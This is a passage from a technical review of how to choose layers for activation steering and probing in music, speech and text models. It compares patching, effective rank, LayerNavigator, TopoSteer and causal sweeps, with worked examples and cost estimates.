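The standard errors are 0.010–0.020, so several of these differences are uncertain. The gain for the mean-difference vector is more convincing than its average suggests, because the score rose for all nine attributes.

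Concept Sliders, which train LoRA adapters, lose about a fifth of their score when confined to the two layers. Staniszewski and colleagues suggest that this method adds new mechanisms instead of using those already in the model. That would fit Wang and Veitch's finding that trained edits can work in places where simple steering vectors don't.

As with speaking rate in speech generators, the layers that best distinguish two prompts aren't always the best ones to steer. AUSteer, for example, selects the activation dimensions whose difference between the prompts most consistently has the same sign. For piano, 59.2% of the selected dimensions were in layer 22 and only 2.4% in layers 7 and 8, but restricting the method to layers 7 and 8 raised its piano score from 0.049 to 0.102. For tempo, 47.7% of the dimensions were already in those two layers, and the restriction lowered the score from 0.092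 to 0.080.

### Tempo and timbre in MusicGen

Facchiano, Strano and colleagues, in *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation* (2025), steered MusicGen-Melody, which generates music as a sequence of audio tokens. They added mean-difference vectors to the model's activations and measured how the music changed. Despite the paper's title, they didn't swap activations between runs.

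They used 100 prompts each for fast, slow, bright and dark music, and took the activations at the token that ends the prompt. The contrasts didn't isolate each attribute very well. One slow prompt describes a "calm acoustic guitar tune" with a soothing mood, while a fast one describes an energetic guitar tune with a lively mood, so the tempo vector may also change the mood. *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control* (2026) tries to avoid this kind of problem in models that generate notes by separating correlated features before steering.

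In a scan over layers with 50 neutral prompts, vectors from layers 10–18 changed tempo and brightness the most. The researchers call these layers a middle block, but if the model has 48 layers, like the MusicGen model in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025), they are only 21–38% of the way through it. Vectors from these layers also pointed in similar directions, which suggests the layers share a representation of each attribute.

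For the final test, Facchiano and colleagues chose the tempo vector from layer 16 and the timbre vector from layer 10. They added the chosen vector at every layer and every generation step, at a strength of 1.25 times the raw mean difference. They measured timbre by the spectral centroid, which is the average frequency weighted by energy. Fréchet audio distance compares the statistics of two sets of recordings, and a lower value means they are more alike.

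| Direction | Measure | Without steering | With steering | Fréchet audio distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Beats per minute | 134.5 | 85.9 | 6.76 |
| Fast | Beats per minute | 134.5 | 176.0 | 4.64 |
| Bright | Spectral centroid | 1,799 | 2,161 | 1.78 |
| Dark | Spectral centroid | 1,799 | 1,077 | 3.49 |

Beyond a strength of about 1.5, the distance rose sharply and the steering became unreliable.

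These results show which layers supply a useful vector, but not which layers should receive it. The description of the scan doesn't specify whether each vector was added at its own layer or at every layer. Adding one vector at every layer worked better than adding each layer's own vector at that layer, but steering only layers 10–18 was not tested.

The two studies tested different edits, so their results on steering every layer don't necessarily conflict. The all-layer edit in ACE-Step gave each layer its own vector, and that approach was also the weaker option in MusicGen.

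### Why patching may work better here than for facts

In GPT-J, causal tracing hardly predicted where an edit would change a fact. Patching seems to be a better predictor in these music models. Three differences could explain why, though none has been tested directly.

The first is how closely the search resembles the edit. If o(slow) and o(fast) are a cross-attention layer's outputs for the two prompts, patching adds roughly o(slow) − o(fast) to the fast run. Steering adds the average of such differences at the same place, although the length of the added vector can vary. Causal tracing and ROME resemble each other much less. But resemblance is probably only part of the answer, since tracing was a poor guide to where to edit even for the editing task most like it.

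Measuring the output can't be the main difference either, because causal tracing also does that. Measuring it does give patching an advantage over a probe or AUSteer's selection, which use only activations.

A second difference is how much the choice of layer matters. ROME succeeded at nearly every layer of GPT-J, so tracing had little variation to predict. In the music models, the prompt enters only through cross-attention, and a few layers account for much of its effect. Steering the wrong layers therefore often fails, so searching for the right ones helps more. This seems the most likely explanation, and it also fits the results for tempo, where steering the other layers still works fairly well and choosing layers helps less.

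The third difference is that the test in the music study was easier to pass. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, while Staniszewski and colleagues compared two selected layers with the other 22 as a group. Steering 22 layers at once can cause more unwanted changes than steering two, which lowers the score even if one of the 22 would work well alone. A stricter test would be to steer each of ACE-Step's 24 layers separately and check whether layers with larger patching impacts get higher scores.

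## How should the layer be chosen for a new model?

The choice of layer depends on whether we want to read a property or change it. If we are training a classifier on an encoder's activations, we can usually find a layer where the property is easy to read with a small labelled test. To change the model's behaviour, we need a layer where an edit affects the output, and the evidence favours finding it with a causal sweep on the new model itself. Scores that take less compute can suggest where to begin, but most of the evidence for them comes from text models, where results are mixed.

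### Choosing a layer to read from

People who reuse an audio encoder usually take its last layer. *Listening at the Right Layer* (ICML 2026) tested this habit on encoders trained in several ways. Using the last layer lowered scores by at least 10 points in about half of the combinations of encoder and task, and the largest drops were 24 to 38 points. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found something similar in text models, where middle layers outperformed the last one by up to 16%.

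The ICML study also tested a way to choose a layer without any labels, using effective rank and isotropy. Effective rank measures how many directions the activations vary in. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) defines it as

ER = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i. If four directions each have a quarter of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 1.18. Some researchers calculate the shares from the singular values without squaring them, which gives 2.23 for the second case, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable. The calculation is cheap. *S-JEPA* (2026), which uses effective rank to pick a layer during training, needs only 2,000 frames per layer.

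Activations are isotropic if they point in all directions about equally. One common test is whether activations for unrelated sounds have a low average cosine similarity. Activations can have a high effective rank without being isotropic. For example, (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0) point almost the same way, with cosines of at least 0.98, so they are far from isotropic. But effective rank is computed after subtracting the mean, (10, 0), which leaves equal variation in both dimensions, so the effective rank is 2, the maximum.

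*Where to Read a Frozen Audio Encoder*, a closely related study, chooses a layer without labels by averaging isotropy with the participation ratio, another measure of how many directions are in use. This choice lowered the character error rate in 11 of 12 combinations of encoder and language with little transcribed speech. The average relative reduction was 17.0%, which would take an error rate of 50% to 41.5%.

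For a given set of recordings, a rule without labels picks the same layer whether we want the words or the speaker's identity, although these can be easiest to read at different depths. The rule also fails for some encoders, including those trained like HuBERT to predict discrete units, because the differences that matter there can lie along a few dominant directions. Aldeneh, Thilak and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* that rank doesn't reliably identify a speech encoder's best layer for a particular task. *Listening at the Right Layer* itself treats the layers picked by geometry as candidates that still need validation.

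A few labels greatly improve the choice of layer. *Where to Read a Frozen Audio Encoder* combines the geometric score with a probe trained on a handful of examples. This recovers 83–89% of the avoidable loss, or about 20 or 21 points if the last layer is 24 points worse than the best one.

For some encoders, the choice of layer hardly matters. *VocSim* (2025) tested all 32 layers of a Whisper encoder on matching sounds of the same kind, and the best layer was typically less than one percentage point more precise than the others. This fits the earlier evidence that Whisper's top layers don't return to encoding acoustics as wav2vec 2.0's do, though the task is also different.

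The layer that one study reports as best doesn't transfer well to other setups either, even with the same encoder and task. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) found that layer 4 of WavLM Base was best for detecting fake speech in recordings unlike the training data, while another group, using different training data and a different classifier, had found layer 11 best. Acoustic properties were easiest to read at layer 1, so probing for them wouldn't have identified layer 4. Testing candidate layers on the actual task is safer.

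### Scoring layers without steering them

The most direct attempt to predict where steering will work is LayerNavigator, which Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, developed for text models. It reuses the activations that produced the steering vector, so it needs no extra data. Each layer gets a score

S = D + C

D is discriminability, the share of the total scatter along the steering vector that comes from the difference between the two groups. C is consistency, the average cosine between the steering vector and the differences within individual pairs. Both have a maximum of 1.

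Suppose a layer has two pairs of activations. In the first, the neutral example is at (−1, 0) and the angry one at (3, 3). In the second, they are at (1, 0) and (5, −3). The differences are (4, 3) and (4, −3), so the steering vector, their mean, is (4, 0). Along this vector, the neutral examples are at −1 and 1 and the angry ones at 3 and 5. The group means are 0 and 4, so the between-group scatter is 16 out of a total of 20 and D is 0.8. Each difference has a cosine of 4/5 with the steering vector, so C is also 0.8 and S is 1.6.

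This calculation doesn't involve running the edited model, so a layer could score well because it holds a clear copy of a property that later layers ignore. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) compared LayerNavigator with random choice when steering five text models towards six personas. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that fits the persona.

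| Text model | No steering | One random layer | One layer, LayerNavigator | Three random layers | Three layers, LayerNavigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 61.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 81.8 |

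When choosing one layer, LayerNavigator beats random choice by at most 3.3 points, and sometimes by almost nothing. When choosing three layers, it does worse than no steering in the two larger Qwen2.5 models.

TopoSteer, Nguyen and colleagues' alternative, scores a layer by how widely the differences between paired examples are spread. When all chosen layers were steered at once, the standard version beat LayerNavigator in seven of 15 comparisons and lost in seven. A version that first scales every difference to length 1 won ten and lost four. This version gives higher scores to layers where the examples point in different directions, whereas C is higher where they agree. These criteria are nearly opposite, yet both work some of the time, so probably neither captures what makes a layer steerable.

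Other results are more favourable. *Predictable Steering* (Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues) found that a simple measure of separation along the steering vector identified the best layer for five behaviours in one text model. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) compared LayerNavigator's choice with the best layer from an exhaustive search. For mean-difference vectors, the choice was within two layers of the best in eight of nine combinations of model and persona, and 23 layers away in the ninth. The study then made small changes to the example questions, designed to defeat steering while keeping the meaning. In Qwen3-14B, these changes moved the choice from one or two layers away from the best to between 9 and 17 layers away on average. Ordinary variation is milder than a deliberate attack, but it would be sensible to recompute any such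 score on a second set of recordings.

The logit lens can also suggest a layer when the desired output is a single word. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) chose the layer where the lens most often gave the correct next word. In Gemma 2 2B, a text model with 26 layers, steering at the chosen layer achieved at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of five kinds of question. For the fifth, geography, the method picked layer 25 instead of layer 22 and achieved 0.1%. Two of the four successes used steering vectors built from only three or four examples of the target answer.

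The same experiments are evidence against two common shortcuts: choosing a layer by probe accuracy and reusing a depth that worked for another attribute. A trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering the early layers had no effect. Steering the middle layer, close to the depth that suited speaking rate, also had no effect, because these one-word answers could only be steered near the output. Billa's method might therefore suit an audio language model that answers "sad" or "happy". It is harder to apply to a sad voice, which doesn't correspond to any one token, or to an encoder with no output vocabulary.

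### What each test measures and costs

The tests differ in how much of the edited model they run. The table assumes 32 layers and 200 recordings, and leaves out the few hundred unedited runs needed for comparison in the last three rows.

| Test | What a good score shows | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | The property can be read at this layer | 200 runs and 32 small classifiers |
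| LayerNavigator | Examples separate along the steering vector and agree with it | No runs beyond those that produce the vector |
| Alignment score, one strength | The edit moves the encoder's output towards the target | 6,400 partial encoder runs, without transcription |
| Activation patching | Activations from another input change the output | 6,400 full runs |
| Causal sweep, four strengths | The intended edit changes the output | 25,600 full runs |

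Probes and LayerNavigator are most useful for ruling layers out. If the two groups overlap completely at a layer, the mean difference there is unlikely to be a good steering vector. The alignment score from the accent experiments tests the edit itself, but it measures the effect only up to the encoder's output, and it selected later layers than WER did. Patching measures the effect on the model's output and has no strength to tune. In the music generators studied in *TADA!*, it found layers that also worked for steering, but it still tests a replacement rather than the edit we intend to use. Skipping a layer, as *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* does, shows whether the model needs that layer, but not whether steering works there.

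A causal sweep measures what we want to know, but its cost multiplies:

32 layers × 4 strengths × 200 utterances = 25,600 transcriptions

At one second each, this takes about seven hours. Testing a speech generator takes longer, because another model has to transcribe and score every output.

We can run fewer transcriptions by doing a coarse sweep and then a fine one. Testing every fourth layer at four strengths on 50 utterances takes 8 × 4 × 50 = 1,600 transcriptions. Testing all 200 utterances on the best of these layers and its three neighbours on each side takes another 7 × 4 × 200 = 5,600. The total is 7,200, or 28% of the full sweep.

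This shortcut can miss a narrow window. In the music generator ACE-Step, the two layers with the most influence were 7 and 8 of 24, and a sweep of layers 2, 6, 10 and so on would skip both. Testing every second layer would always catch a window two layers wide. The coarse stage is also noisy: if an edit corrects 20% of transcripts, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points with 50 utterances, compared with 2.8 with 200. Keeping the two best regions for the fine stage reduces the risk of missing the best layer because of noise or a second peak, but it requires up to 5,600 more transcriptions.

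Neither stage tests combinations of layers. There are 496 pairs among 32 layers, so testing every pair would take 396,800 transcriptions. Single-layer results don't reliably predict how combinations perform, at least in the related problem of removing layers to shrink an encoder. In *X-AuT* (2026), removing layer 5 or layer 8 alone gave similar error rates after brief retraining (6.42% and 6.52%), but removing layers 5 and 6 together gave 6.93%, while removing layers 6 and 8 gave 7.78%. A practical compromise is to find a good single layer first, then try adding a few others while reducing the strength.

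### From a new model to a tested edit

Suppose a team wants a new audio language model to transcribe speakers from Glasgow more accurately. They need to choose a module before comparing layers. In *SALSA*, steering the encoder improved transcripts much more than steering the language backbone, so even a thorough sweep of the backbone alone would have missed most of the gain. The team could run the coarse sweep on both modules and continue with the better one.

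The steering vector should come from contrasting Glaswegian speakers with other speakers reading the same sentences, with many voices in each group. Otherwise it may steer towards one person's voice or one microphone. The team can check for this by building the vector twice, from separate groups of speakers. The two versions should point in similar directions and be closer to each other than to the vector for any related accent. This check would have shown the problem with Moshi's surprise vector, which resembled the one for happiness.

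The team should test several strengths at each layer, because a sweep at one strength can favour a layer just because the push is the right size there. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that in text models a written instruction changes activations more in later layers, so no single absolute strength is likely to suit every layer. The team should express each push as a share of the typical activation length and record the lengths of both. If the highest strength tested gives the best result, they should extend the range. For a speech generator, the test set also needs long passages, since repeated pushes can accumulate.

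The same sweep should measure side effects, with a limit set in advance, such as a rise of 0.5 points in WER on other speakers. Without a limit, the team will tend to choose the strongest edit even if it badly damages the model's other abilities. The team should test recordings that the model already transcribes well, in their usual proportion, along with other accents, languages and tasks. The edit that stopped Whisper small from transcribing noise did little harm to recognition of clean English but badly damaged recognition of Chinese. Billa divides the steering effect by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. That ratio is convenient for ranking layers, but an average over unrelated inputs can hide a collapse in performance on one language.

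Comparing the chosen vector with random ones shows whether the choice of vector matters or any disturbance would have the same effect, and this comparison answered the same question for emotion in Moshi. Testing five random vectors of the same length, at the chosen layer and strength, requires 1,000 more transcriptions. The team should also test a vector between two groups of speakers with the same accent. If this vector helps as much as the Glasgow vector, the gain has little to do with accent.

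Finally, the team should fix the layer and strength and test them once on new speakers reading new sentences. The best of many settings looks better than it is, and the best layer may differ on new data. *Which Layer to Trust?* (2026) measured this effect in detectors of fake singing, which read a layer rather than steer it. Layers chosen on development data had error rates higher than the best layers on the test data, by 2.3 percentage points for one encoder and 4.1 for the other. The development data may have been too easy to rank the layers, or its fakes may have been too unlike those in the test data.

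The new recordings should include noisy ones. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues found in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* that Whisper small's embeddings kept their direction when the audio was corrupted, but the sparse features that a classifier relied on stopped responding. An edit to such features might work in a quiet room but fail on a phone call. If the edit fails this final test and the team changes the layer or strength, they will need to confirm the new choice on another group of speakers.
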